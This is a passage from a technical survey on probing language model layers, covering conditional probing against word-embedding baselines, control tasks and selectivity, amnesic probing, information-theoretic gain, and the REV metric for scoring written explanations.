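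Accuracy shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. From layer 4 to layer 12, accuracy falls from 97.6% to 96.9% for a probe on the layer alone, and from 97.7% to 97.5% for a probe on both the layer and layer zero.

The gap between the two scores is what the word embedding would add to the layer. For coarse tags, it grows from 0.004 bits at layer 1 to 0.045 bits at layer 12. Between layers 4 and 12, the single-layer probe's loss rises by 0.044 bits, but the joined probe's loss rises by only 0.007, so layer zero makes up for about five sixths of the decline. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that information unavailable in layer zero persists into the deeper layers and that only information already available in layer zero decays. This is very nearly right, but a little of what context adds probably fades as well, because the small drop in the conditional score at layer 12 is larger than the error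 of 0.001 bits in their check with two copies of layer zero.

Independent evidence also suggests that the word itself becomes less prominent with depth. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences and found them much less similar in the upper layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, a single fixed vector for a word could explain less than 5% of the variance in its contextual vectors. These results describe the geometry of the vectors, though, and a linear probe may still recover a word from directions that account for little of the variance.

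Dependency labels behave differently from part of speech. Conditioning raises their score by 0.064 bits at layer 1, 0.026 at layer 3, and 0.064 at layer 12. This makes the layers more alike, but the middle layers remain clearly the best. The 2021 paper reports in its introduction that the trend changes only for part of speech, but its results section more accurately notes that the differences between layers shrink for dependency labels.

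Conditioning changes little for named entities and sentiment. The gap between the two scores for named entities never exceeds 0.009 bits, and sentiment peaks at layer 7 on both scores. A linear probe on one of these layers can already extract nearly all the information about the property that it could get from the embeddings, so adding the embeddings helps little.

These results come from English text and two models, and Hewitt and colleagues report one loss per probe with no measure of its spread. The part-of-speech contrast is large enough to hold despite these limits.

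### Gains from one layer to the next

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argued that a property's place in a network should be where the information emerges, and that how long later layers carry it matters less. They kept the two kinds of score but changed the baseline from layer zero to the layer immediately below. For layer $i$, the local conditional score is

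$$\mathrm{LCP}_i = \mathrm{Acc}([R_i; R_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(R_{i-1}),$$

where Acc is the accuracy of a probe. The local baselined score is simply $\mathrm{Acc}(R_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(R_{i-1})$, the slope of an ordinary accuracy curve.

They tested BERT models for seven languages: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They trained probes with 64 hidden units on material from only 1,000 sentences per language and averaged each accuracy over ten random seeds. For part of speech, they scored words with their most frequent tag separately from words with any other tag. In the running example, "record" as a noun would fall in the first group and "record" as a verb in the second. They expected the second group to depend on deeper layers because identifying those tags requires context.

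The table gives the layer with the highest score, averaged over the seven models.

| Score | Most frequent tag | Other tags |
|---|---|---|
| Baselined, against layer zero | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Conditional, against layer zero | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Baselined, against the previous layer | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Conditional, against the previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Conditioning on layer zero moves the best layer deeper, as in the 2021 study, but by 3.7 layers for the most frequent tags and only 1.5 for the others. In four of the seven models, the conditional score peaks earlier for the other tags than for the most frequent ones. In English BERT, for instance, it peaks at layer 8 for the other tags and layer 10 for the most frequent ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore reject the idea that tags requiring context explain the deeper peaks. They add that scores for those tags drop more steeply in the later layers of five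 of the models.

This counts against the claim that context-dependent tags emerge late, but much less against the finding that part of speech stays accessible. The embedding supplies a word's most frequent tag. When a deep layer has lost some of that information, the joined probe gets it back from layer zero, so conditioning should help deep layers most on the most frequent tags. The steeper drop for other tags is a more serious problem, since it suggests that deep layers lose some of what context had added. But the drop is steeper partly because layer zero does badly on unusual tags, so context improves accuracy on them by far more points and there is more to lose. Words with these tags are also a small share of the text, so a noticeable drop for them has only a small effect on an overall score such as the one in the 2021 study.

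The local scores are highest at the very bottom, and for unusual tags the largest gain usually comes in layer 1, the first layer with access to the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the most useful features may be quite shallow. This is plausible for a word like "record", where the previous word is often enough to determine the tag.

To compare tasks with different overall accuracies, they also computed each layer's contribution as a share of all the gains in the network:

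$$\mathrm{EMI}_i = \frac{\max(0, \mathrm{LCP}_i)}{\sum_k \max(0, \mathrm{LCP}_k)}.$$

On average, layer 1 contributes 24% of the gains for the most frequent tags and 35% for the others. The first three layers together contribute almost equal shares, 76% and 77%. Results were closer to expectation for a second pair of tasks, which involve predicting the position of the word that a given word depends on and the position of the word that one depends on in turn. The first three layers contribute 67% of the gains for the nearer word and 61% for the more distant one.

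The models behind these averages differ widely. Layer 1 contributes 55% of the gains for unusual tags in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. The models differ in language, training data and some training details, so the cause is unclear. Setting negative gains to zero also biases the results. Where results are flat across layers, random error produces small gains and losses, and the formula counts only the gains. Deep layers can then get a share of the total without adding anything, so the true share of the early layers may be higher than reported.

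Conditioning made less difference here than against layer zero. For part of speech, it changed the contributions by about 6 percentage points on average, while the two groups of tags differed by about 17. A layer and the one below it are so similar that the lower one rarely adds much. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that the simpler subtraction may be good enough for local gains, although they prefer conditioning on theoretical grounds.

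The local conditional score also differs from Tenney and colleagues' differential score because it conditions on one earlier layer instead of all of them. If a bit of information is accessible in layer 1, inaccessible in layer 2 and accessible again in layer 3, the local score counts it twice, while the differential score counts it once, at layer 1. Conditioning on layer zero gives layers 1 and 3 a full bit each and layer 2 nothing. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that this could happen in Transformers, because residual connections carry a layer's input past its computation and let information skip layers.

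### Evidence from newer models

Most of the work so far concerns models from 2018 and 2019. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) extended layer-wise probing to six languages and 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They probed each word for its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walks" and "walked"), and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

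The lemma was easiest to recover in the first few layers. The accuracy of linear probes began between 80% and 100% and declined with depth, most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-large, where it fell from about 90% to 30%. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. Probes with a hidden layer were more accurate and their accuracy declined less, so much of the lexical information was still present in a form that linear probes could not use. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 90% and 100% in almost every layer and model, though it was somewhat lower in Turkish, and adding a hidden layer barely improved it.

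The decline for lemmas matches the explanation of the RoBERTa results, in which the word itself becomes harder to extract linearly with depth. But Li and Subramani do not condition on a baseline, since they never give the probe the layer-zero embedding alongside a deeper layer. They report accuracy at each layer and a comparison against control tasks, so their flat curve for inflection is hard to compare with the 2021 finding. RoBERTa's accuracy on coarse part of speech would also look flat on a scale from 0 to 100%, because it stays between 96.8% and 97.6% from layer 1 to layer 12, and the decline became clear only in the log loss.

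A conditional probe would also help separate how much the word form and its context may each contribute to the inflection scores. "Walked" is never in the present tense, whatever the sentence, but "put" may be present or past, and "sheep" may be singular or plural. High accuracy on inflection could come mostly from words like "walked". Conditioning on layer zero would isolate what context adds for words like "put". It would help little with lemmas, because a word usually determines its lemma, which leaves almost nothing for a deeper layer to add.

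The way researchers extract a word's vector may matter too. When a model splits a word into pieces, Li and Subramani use the last piece, while Hewitt and colleagues average them all. *Where meaning lives* (2026) points out that most studies use only one extraction method, so a property's apparent location could be an artefact of that choice. It applies three methods to ten Transformer models, but its linear probes measure what can be recovered from each layer about 58 psycholinguistic features of words, not what the layer adds beyond a baseline. Garg's work on Othello-GPT does report conditional scores, but they concern the squares of a game board rather than language. The main 2021 result was that part-of-speech information stays on a plateau once the probe has the word, and the evidence for it still comes chiefly from ELMo, RoBERTa and the seven BERT models.

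### From accessible to used

Even a well-chosen baseline cannot show that a network uses the information a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this directly by removing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how its word predictions changed.

Elazar and colleagues removed information with iterative nullspace projection. This algorithm trains a linear probe for the property, finds the directions the probe relies on, and projects the vectors so that they no longer vary along those directions. It then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until a probe's accuracy is within a point of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

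The table shows the results for BERT's final layer when the model could see the word it was predicting. With nothing removed, its accuracy was 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
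| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part of speech hurt BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions, so the predictions depend on part of speech or on something closely correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct coarse tags after removing them and retrained its output layer, which restored its accuracy. The evidence on dependency labels is weaker because the method removed nearly the whole vector, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage.

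Information that a probe can extract from a representation may not matter for word prediction. For example, a probe could detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction at all. This may be because BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

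Elazar and colleagues removed each property at one layer at a time and let the rest of the network run as usual. When the model could see the word, removing coarse part of speech had the largest effect at layer 11, where it reduced the model's accuracy by 41 percentage points more than the random control did. Yet a probe could extract part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues' method had placed part of speech early in BERT. In RoBERTa, layer 11 has one of the worst baselined scores for part of speech, but its conditional score is close to the best. Conditioning therefore at least avoids giving the impression that such a deep layer is of little use for part of speech.

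The layer 11 result does not confirm the conditional scores, because RoBERTa and BERT are different models and a late removal leaves the network fewer layers in which to recover what was lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it, and probes on them were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal. After removal from a higher layer, the loss was between 17 and 46 points. Layer 11 may therefore matter so much partly because only one layer follows it.

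The results were different when the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training. Removing coarse part of speech then did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, even though probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. A property can therefore matter at a layer where it is hard to extract. Conditioning on layer zero would not help explain this, because layer zero has the same word vector at a masked position whatever the hidden word is. It cannot supply anything that a deeper layer lacks, so the baselined and conditional scores would be practically the same.

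The effect of removal also varied by word type. When the word was masked, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", or from "of" to "say". A layer's average part-of-speech score, whether baselined or conditional, doesn't show these differences between word types.

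Elazar and colleagues caution that their method removes only what linear probes can find, and that it may also remove features that merely correlate with the property. The method also doesn't match what conditional probing measures, because it removes all the linearly accessible information about part of speech, including whatever the word embedding would have provided. The damage at layer 11 could come from losing the information that a word is usually a noun as easily as from losing the information that it is a verb in this sentence. To test whether a network uses what a layer adds to the word embedding, an experiment would have to remove only the second kind of information.

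## Comparison with control tasks and control functions

Conditional probing addresses a question that arose from control tasks, an earlier method for measuring how much of a probe's accuracy depends on the word alone. Control tasks change the labels a probe has to predict, while control functions, introduced a year later, change the input and are closer to conditional probing.

### Random labels for words

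Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe's accuracy reflected the representation or the probe's own ability to memorise a tag for each word. For part-of-speech tagging, a researcher builds and uses a control task like this:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each distinct word, using the tags' real frequencies.
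3. Replace the real tag of every occurrence of the word with its random tag, in both the training text and the test text.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract the new probe's test accuracy from that of the probe for the real tags. The difference is called selectivity.

Suppose "record" is randomly assigned the preposition tag. It then counts as a preposition in both "they record every call" and "she broke the record", so grammar and context don't help the probe predict the tag. The probe can predict it reliably only if it can identify the word from its vector and memorized the word's tag during training. It can only guess the tags of test words that never occur in training, so its highest possible accuracy is the share of test words seen in training plus any correct guesses on the rest.

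A control task can measure how much a probe can memorise because it gives every occurrence of a word the same random label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles labels among individual examples, and the average accuracy of its probes on 13 language models drops to 33.2%, which is chance for its three classes. A probe of any size would do equally badly, because the shuffled training labels have no connection to the test labels. Such a shuffle can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure memorisation.

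Hewitt and Liang compared probes on ELMo's first contextual layer. A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by over 21 points on the random tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to limit such probes, but it did not consistently raise their selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units was much more effective, raising selectivity to 16.6 points while accuracy on the real tags stayed at 97.2%.

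### ELMo's two layers

They then compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained LSTM that reads the same word embeddings. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivities in percentage points.

| Representation | Linear, real tags | Linear, random tags | Linear, selectivity | Hidden layer, real tags | Hidden layer, random tags | Hidden layer, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
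| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 2 is 0.6 points less accurate than layer 1 but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents part of speech better. They proposed that probes may do slightly better on layer 1 because words are easier to identify from it. They also pointed out that layer 2 is hardly more accurate than the untrained network. Its much higher selectivity suggests that probes on layer 2 get their accuracy from something other than word identity.

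All of layer 2's advantage in selectivity comes from the random tags, on which accuracy is 6.0 points lower than with layer 1. The paper describes layer 2 as more selective for every probe on both of its tasks, but the simplest probe is an exception on the second task, which is to find the word that a given word depends on. The control for that task makes each distinct word always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe's selectivity drops from 6.7 on layer 1 to 6.2 on layer 2, because accuracy falls slightly more on the real task than on the control.

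*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) supports the idea that the word becomes harder to identify with depth. For probes with two hidden layers of 500 units, accuracy on the random tags falls from 96.2% at ELMo's layer 0 to 92.1% at layer 1 and 86.5% at layer 2. The paper also reports description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe, which grows when a probe needs more examples or more complexity to learn a task. Computed one way, the description length of the random tags is 313, 547 and 755 kilobits at the three layers, so memorising them gets much harder with depth even where accuracy remains high. The real tags take 170, 93 and 112 kilobits, so part of speech is easiest to learn from layer 1, although layer 2 is more selective.

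Conditioning on layer zero also left layer 1 ahead on part of speech, though by a smaller margin than subtraction did. Selectivity and conditional probing therefore rank the two layers differently.

### Changing the labels or changing the inputs

All the scores so far are differences between two probes:

| Score | First probe | Probe whose score is subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Real labels from $R$ | Random word labels from $R$ |
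| Baselined | Real labels from $R$ | Real labels from $B$ |
| Conditional | Real labels from $B$ and $R$ | Real labels from $B$ |

The second probe in a selectivity score is trained only on labels assigned arbitrarily to words, so its accuracy measures how easily this kind of probe can learn such labels from these vectors, not how well the word predicts part of speech. Conditional probing trains both probes on the real labels and gives each the word as input, so neither has to extract the word from the layer.

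The earlier two-bit example shows what follows for comparing layers. The label is the pair $(a,c)$, layer 1 holds $a$ and a copy of $c$ that is wrong 11% of the time, and layer 2 holds only $c$. The baseline $a$ plays the part of the word, so let the control task give its two values different labels. Layer 1 contains $a$ and gets every control label right, while layer 2 has to guess:

$$\text{layer 1: } 0.89 - 1 = -0.11, \qquad \text{layer 2: } 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.$$

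Selectivity ranks layer 2 above layer 1, as conditioning does, but partly for a bad reason. Layer 1 is 39 points more accurate on the real labels, but layer 2 has higher selectivity because it lacks word identity, which lowers its control accuracy by 50 points.

Selectivity can rank a layer higher even when it is worse on both bits. If layer 2's copy of $c$ is wrong 20% of the time, it is less accurate than layer 1's, and layer 2 still has no information about $a$. A probe on layer 2 then predicts 40% of the real labels and 50% of the control labels correctly, so its selectivity is $-0.10$, which is still higher than layer 1's $-0.11$. Conditional probing ranks the layers correctly, since adding layer 1 to the baseline raises accuracy by 39 points and adding the worse layer 2 raises it by 30.

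Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations. A representation can have high selectivity because the word has become hard to identify from it. In that case, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* is too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative at every point for two properties: the distance from a word to the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the parse tree. They attribute this to the control labels requiring only the word itself, which a linear probe can easily read from the vectors, while the real labels depend more on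 context. Negative selectivity like this doesn't mean that the model lacks the property.

Selectivity for these two properties nevertheless rose steadily as the models trained. Control scores barely changed during training, so for many properties subtracting them shifted the curve of real scores by a nearly constant amount and left the trend intact, as subtracting a fixed baseline would. This doesn't hold for ELMo's layers, whose control accuracies are 6 points apart.

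### Control functions and gain

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts the need for a control but replaces random labels with a control function $c$, which takes a representation and removes some of its information. The paper calls the resulting loss of mutual information the gain:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)).$$

The control functions in "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" remove the context. In theory, a control function $c$ maps a contextual vector to its word, then maps that word to a fixed vector. In practice, researchers can skip the first step because they already know the word. The fixed vector is either a fastText vector or a representation of word identity alone.

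The paper used multilayer probes to estimate the gain of multilingual BERT, in bits, for part of speech and dependency labels in eleven languages. To predict a word's dependency label, the probe received the vectors of both that word and the word it depends on. Six of the languages show the range of gains.

| Language | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over word identity | Dependency label, over fastText | Dependency label, over word identity |
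|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |

The negative gains are the estimation errors discussed earlier. On dependency labels, the gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages but never more than about 12% of the labels' entropy. The paper concludes that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does, and that part-of-speech tagging may be a poor test of contextual representations.

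The percentages understate BERT's gain over fastText because they divide by all the uncertainty about the label, including the part removed by knowing the word. For English dependency labels, the total uncertainty is 4.48 bits. FastText leaves 1.00 bit and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes over half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. For English part of speech, it removes about two fifths.

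### Why the Shannon quantities agree

The gain is a difference between two totals, yet the paper interprets it as conditional mutual information. For Shannon information this is correct. The chain rule splits the information in $R$ and $B$ together in two ways:

$$I(Y;R,B) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;B \mid R) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;R \mid B).$$

If $B = c(R)$, then anyone who has $R$ can compute $B$, so $I(Y;B \mid R) = 0$. What remains is

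$$I(Y;R) - I(Y;B) = I(Y;R \mid B).$$

In the two-bit example, the equality holds for layer 1, which contains the baseline $a$, but fails for layer 2, which does not determine $a$.

The step that can fail with a restricted family is setting $I(Y;B \mid R)$ to zero, because the corresponding quantity, $I_V(B \to Y \mid R)$, can be positive even when $R$ determines $B$, as in the earlier example where the layer is $x$ and the baseline is $x^2$.

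Accuracy on a control task roughly indicates how well a probe can recover the word from a layer. If a linear probe could reconstruct word identity from a layer, with one coordinate per word, it could assign any tag to any word, so its control accuracy would be close to the ceiling and adding a word-level baseline would not help. In fact, a linear probe predicts 71% of the random tags correctly from ELMo's layer 1 and 65% from layer 2. In Hewitt and colleagues' results for coarse part of speech, the gap between the conditional and baselined scores grows from 0.02 bits at layer 1 to 0.04 bits at layer 2. The two measures need not change together, because the gap reflects only what the word reveals about part of speech. A layer could lose information about which noun a word is but keep the information that it is a noun.

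Using unrestricted probes would restore the equality, but at a high price. If every contextual vector determines its whole sentence $S$, as the 2020 paper assumes for BERT, then the gain over the word $W$ is

$$I(Y;S) - I(Y;W) = I(Y;S \mid W).$$

This formula has no term for the layer. It measures how much the sentence reveals about a word's tag beyond the word itself. That is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every layer from which the sentence can be recovered, as the paper itself concludes. Such layers differ in this respect only when the predictor is limited, and then a researcher has to choose between subtracting and conditioning.

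### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions amount to almost the same thing. They first express both in log loss. A probe's loss is the true conditional entropy plus an excess $e$ that reflects how far the probe is from the best possible predictor. With $C$ for the random control label, the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real one is

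$$I(Y;R) - I(C;R) + \big[H(C) - H(Y)\big] + e_C - e_Y.$$

For a control function, the loss from $B$ minus the loss from $R$ is

$$I(Y;R) - I(Y;B) + e_B - e_Y.$$

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that $C$ is independent of $R$, so $I(C;R)$ is zero. The entropies in brackets are constants. Each score then estimates information about $Y$ with an error equal to the difference between two excess losses. In an appendix, they also assume that $B$ carries no information about $Y$ and conclude that the two errors differ only by irrelevant terms.

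The algebra is correct, but the assumptions do not describe the controls that people use. Hewitt and Liang's random tag is fixed for each word, and the vector contains a lot of information about the word. If $C$ were independent of $R$, no probe could get 65% or 71% of the random tags right. When $R$ fully determines the word, $I(C;R)$ equals $H(C)$, its largest possible value, and the entire loss on the control task is excess loss. The assumption about $B$ also fails, since word identity is an excellent predictor of part of speech. The equivalence holds for controls made of pure noise, where both scores reduce to the ordinary probe loss plus a constant.

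Their experiment also shows less agreement between the two criteria than they suggest. They trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the combinations by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe the criteria as highly agreeing because these figures are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion. But those correlations are also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18.

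The two criteria agreed more on practical advice. By both, stopping training before about 24,000 steps could hurt, a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) helped, and a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than simpler probes. But they can disagree when comparing layers. On ELMo's two layers, subtracting any fixed baseline puts layer 1 ahead for part of speech, while selectivity puts layer 2 ahead. So the criteria aren't equivalent for comparing layers, although Belinkov cites the paper as showing that they are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

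### Objections to random labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a control task is trivial and looks nothing like language. Each word always has the same label, so a lookup table with no learned parameters does as well as any method could. If 3% of test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of them, the table is right 97.4% of the time. The objection is correct, but the table receives the word itself, whereas the probe has to identify it from a vector. The task is therefore a reasonable test of memorising, but it gives a poor estimate of how much a probe memorises on the real task, because real tags follow patterns. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors and similar tags, so a probe can learn many of them together.

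Labels can be randomised in a way that keeps more of the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls gives every state at a position the same random label, just as a control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. All 50 main probes beat this shuffled control.

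Applied to words, the second control would shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word. "Record" would still be a noun three times in four, but in randomly chosen sentences. If $Y'$ is the shuffled tag and $R$ determines the word, then $H(Y' \mid R) = H(Y \mid W)$, and therefore

$$H(Y' \mid R) - H(Y \mid R) = I(Y;R \mid W).$$

So changing the labels can also estimate conditional information, provided that the new labels preserve what the baseline predicts. If the probe is restricted, the researcher should still give the word to both probes. The procedure is then the same as the earlier check that shuffles a layer's vectors among occurrences of the same word.

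A second objection in the 2020 paper is that memorising is a normal part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to favour probes that memorise poorly. However, a speaker who has learned that "go" is a verb knows some English, but a probe that has learned this from tagged examples shows only that the vector identifies "go". Hewitt and Liang also asked for both high accuracy and high selectivity, which rules out probes that are simply weak.

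They gave one example of how an unselective probe can mislead. Their probe with a hidden layer often tagged words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, where the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspected that the larger probe was combining separate signs of a plural and of a name, which ELMo itself may not combine. The 2020 paper replies that the larger probe is more accurate overall and so less likely to mislead, but the difference in accuracy is small (97.3% against 97.2%).

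The deeper dispute is over whether "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" are different explanations of a high score. The 2020 paper calls this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction on the grounds that a low loss requires both high mutual information and a small excess loss. But the excess loss can never be negative, so apart from sampling error, a better probe cannot make the information look larger than it is. The 2020 paper is therefore right under Shannon's definition of information. The distinction is still useful for asking how simply the network stores a property, because a probe that can memorise almost any labelling does not test any particular hypothesis about that.

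In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) challenged the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that prepends trained vectors to GPT-2's input so that the model itself outputs the tag. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
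|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8 for the other methods. It does best on the other test because it learns almost nothing from an untrained model. Li and colleagues also point out that accuracy on the random tags falls when the model is untrained. If accuracy on those tags measured only the probe, it would not depend on the model's weights.

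This refutes the claim in Hewitt and Liang's abstract. It is a weaker objection to their method, since they also wrote that a probe has to identify each word from its vector, and their ELMo comparison relies on some vectors making this easier than others. A control score describes a probe and a representation together, so it is hard to use for ranking representations.

### Using a control task with conditional probing

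A control task is unnecessary when memorised labels cannot help on the test set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes language models for how often a letter occurs in a word, and none of its test words or their tokens occur in the training data. Its probes are over 80% accurate at most layers, which memorising pairs of words and counts cannot explain. A baseline is still needed, because probes on individual tokens are more than 90% accurate in the first layers, so much of the information may already be in the embeddings. Only a comparison with layer zero would show what later layers add.

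Control tasks are also awkward for properties of whole sentences, as Belinkov notes, because sentences rarely repeat and there is no obvious unit to give a fixed random label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three checks for longer texts. The first shuffles the training labels, the second compresses the model's hidden states with a random projection, and the third replaces them with weighted counts of short letter sequences from the text. The paper rightly treats the results as complementary, because shuffling tests the labels and the other two checks test simpler inputs. Measuring what the hidden states add to the letter-sequence counts would require another probe that receives both.

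For word-level properties, Hewitt and Liang's control task adds little to a linear conditional probe whose baseline is word identity. The probe with the representation and the probe without it both receive the word, so both can memorise a tag for it, and the benefit of memorising largely cancels in the difference between their scores. The control task is more useful when the baseline is layer zero. A researcher can give each word a random tag and compute the conditional score for those tags. The tags depend only on the word, so a clearly positive score means that the layer being tested makes the word easier for the probe to identify than layer zero does. Some of the score on the real tags may then come from this easier identification rather than from context.

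Probes with hidden layers can also memorise which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag, as with Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM. Supplying the word as a baseline does not prevent this. A suitable control would give a random tag to each pair of a word and the word before it, as Wang and colleagues do for properties of word pairs. They keep the pairs in the training and test data separate, so their control probes cannot predict the test labels. A control that measures memorisation needs the same pairs in both. If a layer raises accuracy on these random tags nearly as much as on the real ones, its conditional score may be due more to memorised word pairs than to what the network has learned about grammar.

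## Conditioning on other baselines

The baseline in conditional V-information can be something other than a word. Researchers have used the measure to score written explanations, forecasts and descriptions of people. Many studies of probes on current language models address a similar question, with the visible text or an existing detector as the baseline, but few of them truly condition on it.

### Written explanations

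Suppose a language model answers the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" with "refrigerator", and explains that personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The explanation only restates the question and answer as one sentence. Older metrics compare how accurately a model predicts the answer with and without the explanation, so this explanation scores highly because it contains the answer.

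Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) made the repetition the baseline in *REV*. $Y$ is the answer, $B$ is the sentence that joins question and answer, and $R$ is the explanation. The family is T5 Large, a language model that they fine-tuned once to produce the answer from $B$ and once from $B$ and $R$ together. An explanation's score is the answer's log-probability under the second model minus its log-probability under the first. Because both models receive $B$, the average score over a test set estimates $I_V(R \to Y \mid B)$.

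Chen and colleagues scored explanations written by people and explanations generated by a T5 Large model. The model either explained a correct answer it was given or produced both the answer and the explanation, in either order. ECQA and CoS-E contain five-choice commonsense questions, QuaRTz contains two-choice questions, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

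| Dataset | Human-written | Model, given correct answer | Model, answer first | Model, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Crowdworkers who judged 230 ECQA questions ranked the four sources in the same order as REV, while the two older metrics reversed the order of the last two. On CoS-E, whose human explanations have known quality problems, the model's explanations for correct answers scored higher than the human ones, even though Chen and colleagues trained their evaluation models only on human explanations, which should put generated ones at a disadvantage.

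Even when the baseline contains the answer, the evaluation model has to work out which words are the answer, because it receives only the joined sentence. This seems to be hard on QuaRTz, where explanations reduced the loss by up to 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Guessing at random between two known options would give a loss of only 0.69 nats, or one bit. Some of the reduction probably came from explanations showing the model which words were the answer, rather than giving a reason for it.

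Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found an example of this problem in *RORA*. An explanation that only repeats the question scores 0.436 under REV, higher than any explanation in their two main comparisons, because comparing the question with the joined sentence shows which part is the answer. They argue that the question is a more natural baseline, since a person judging an explanation has always read it.

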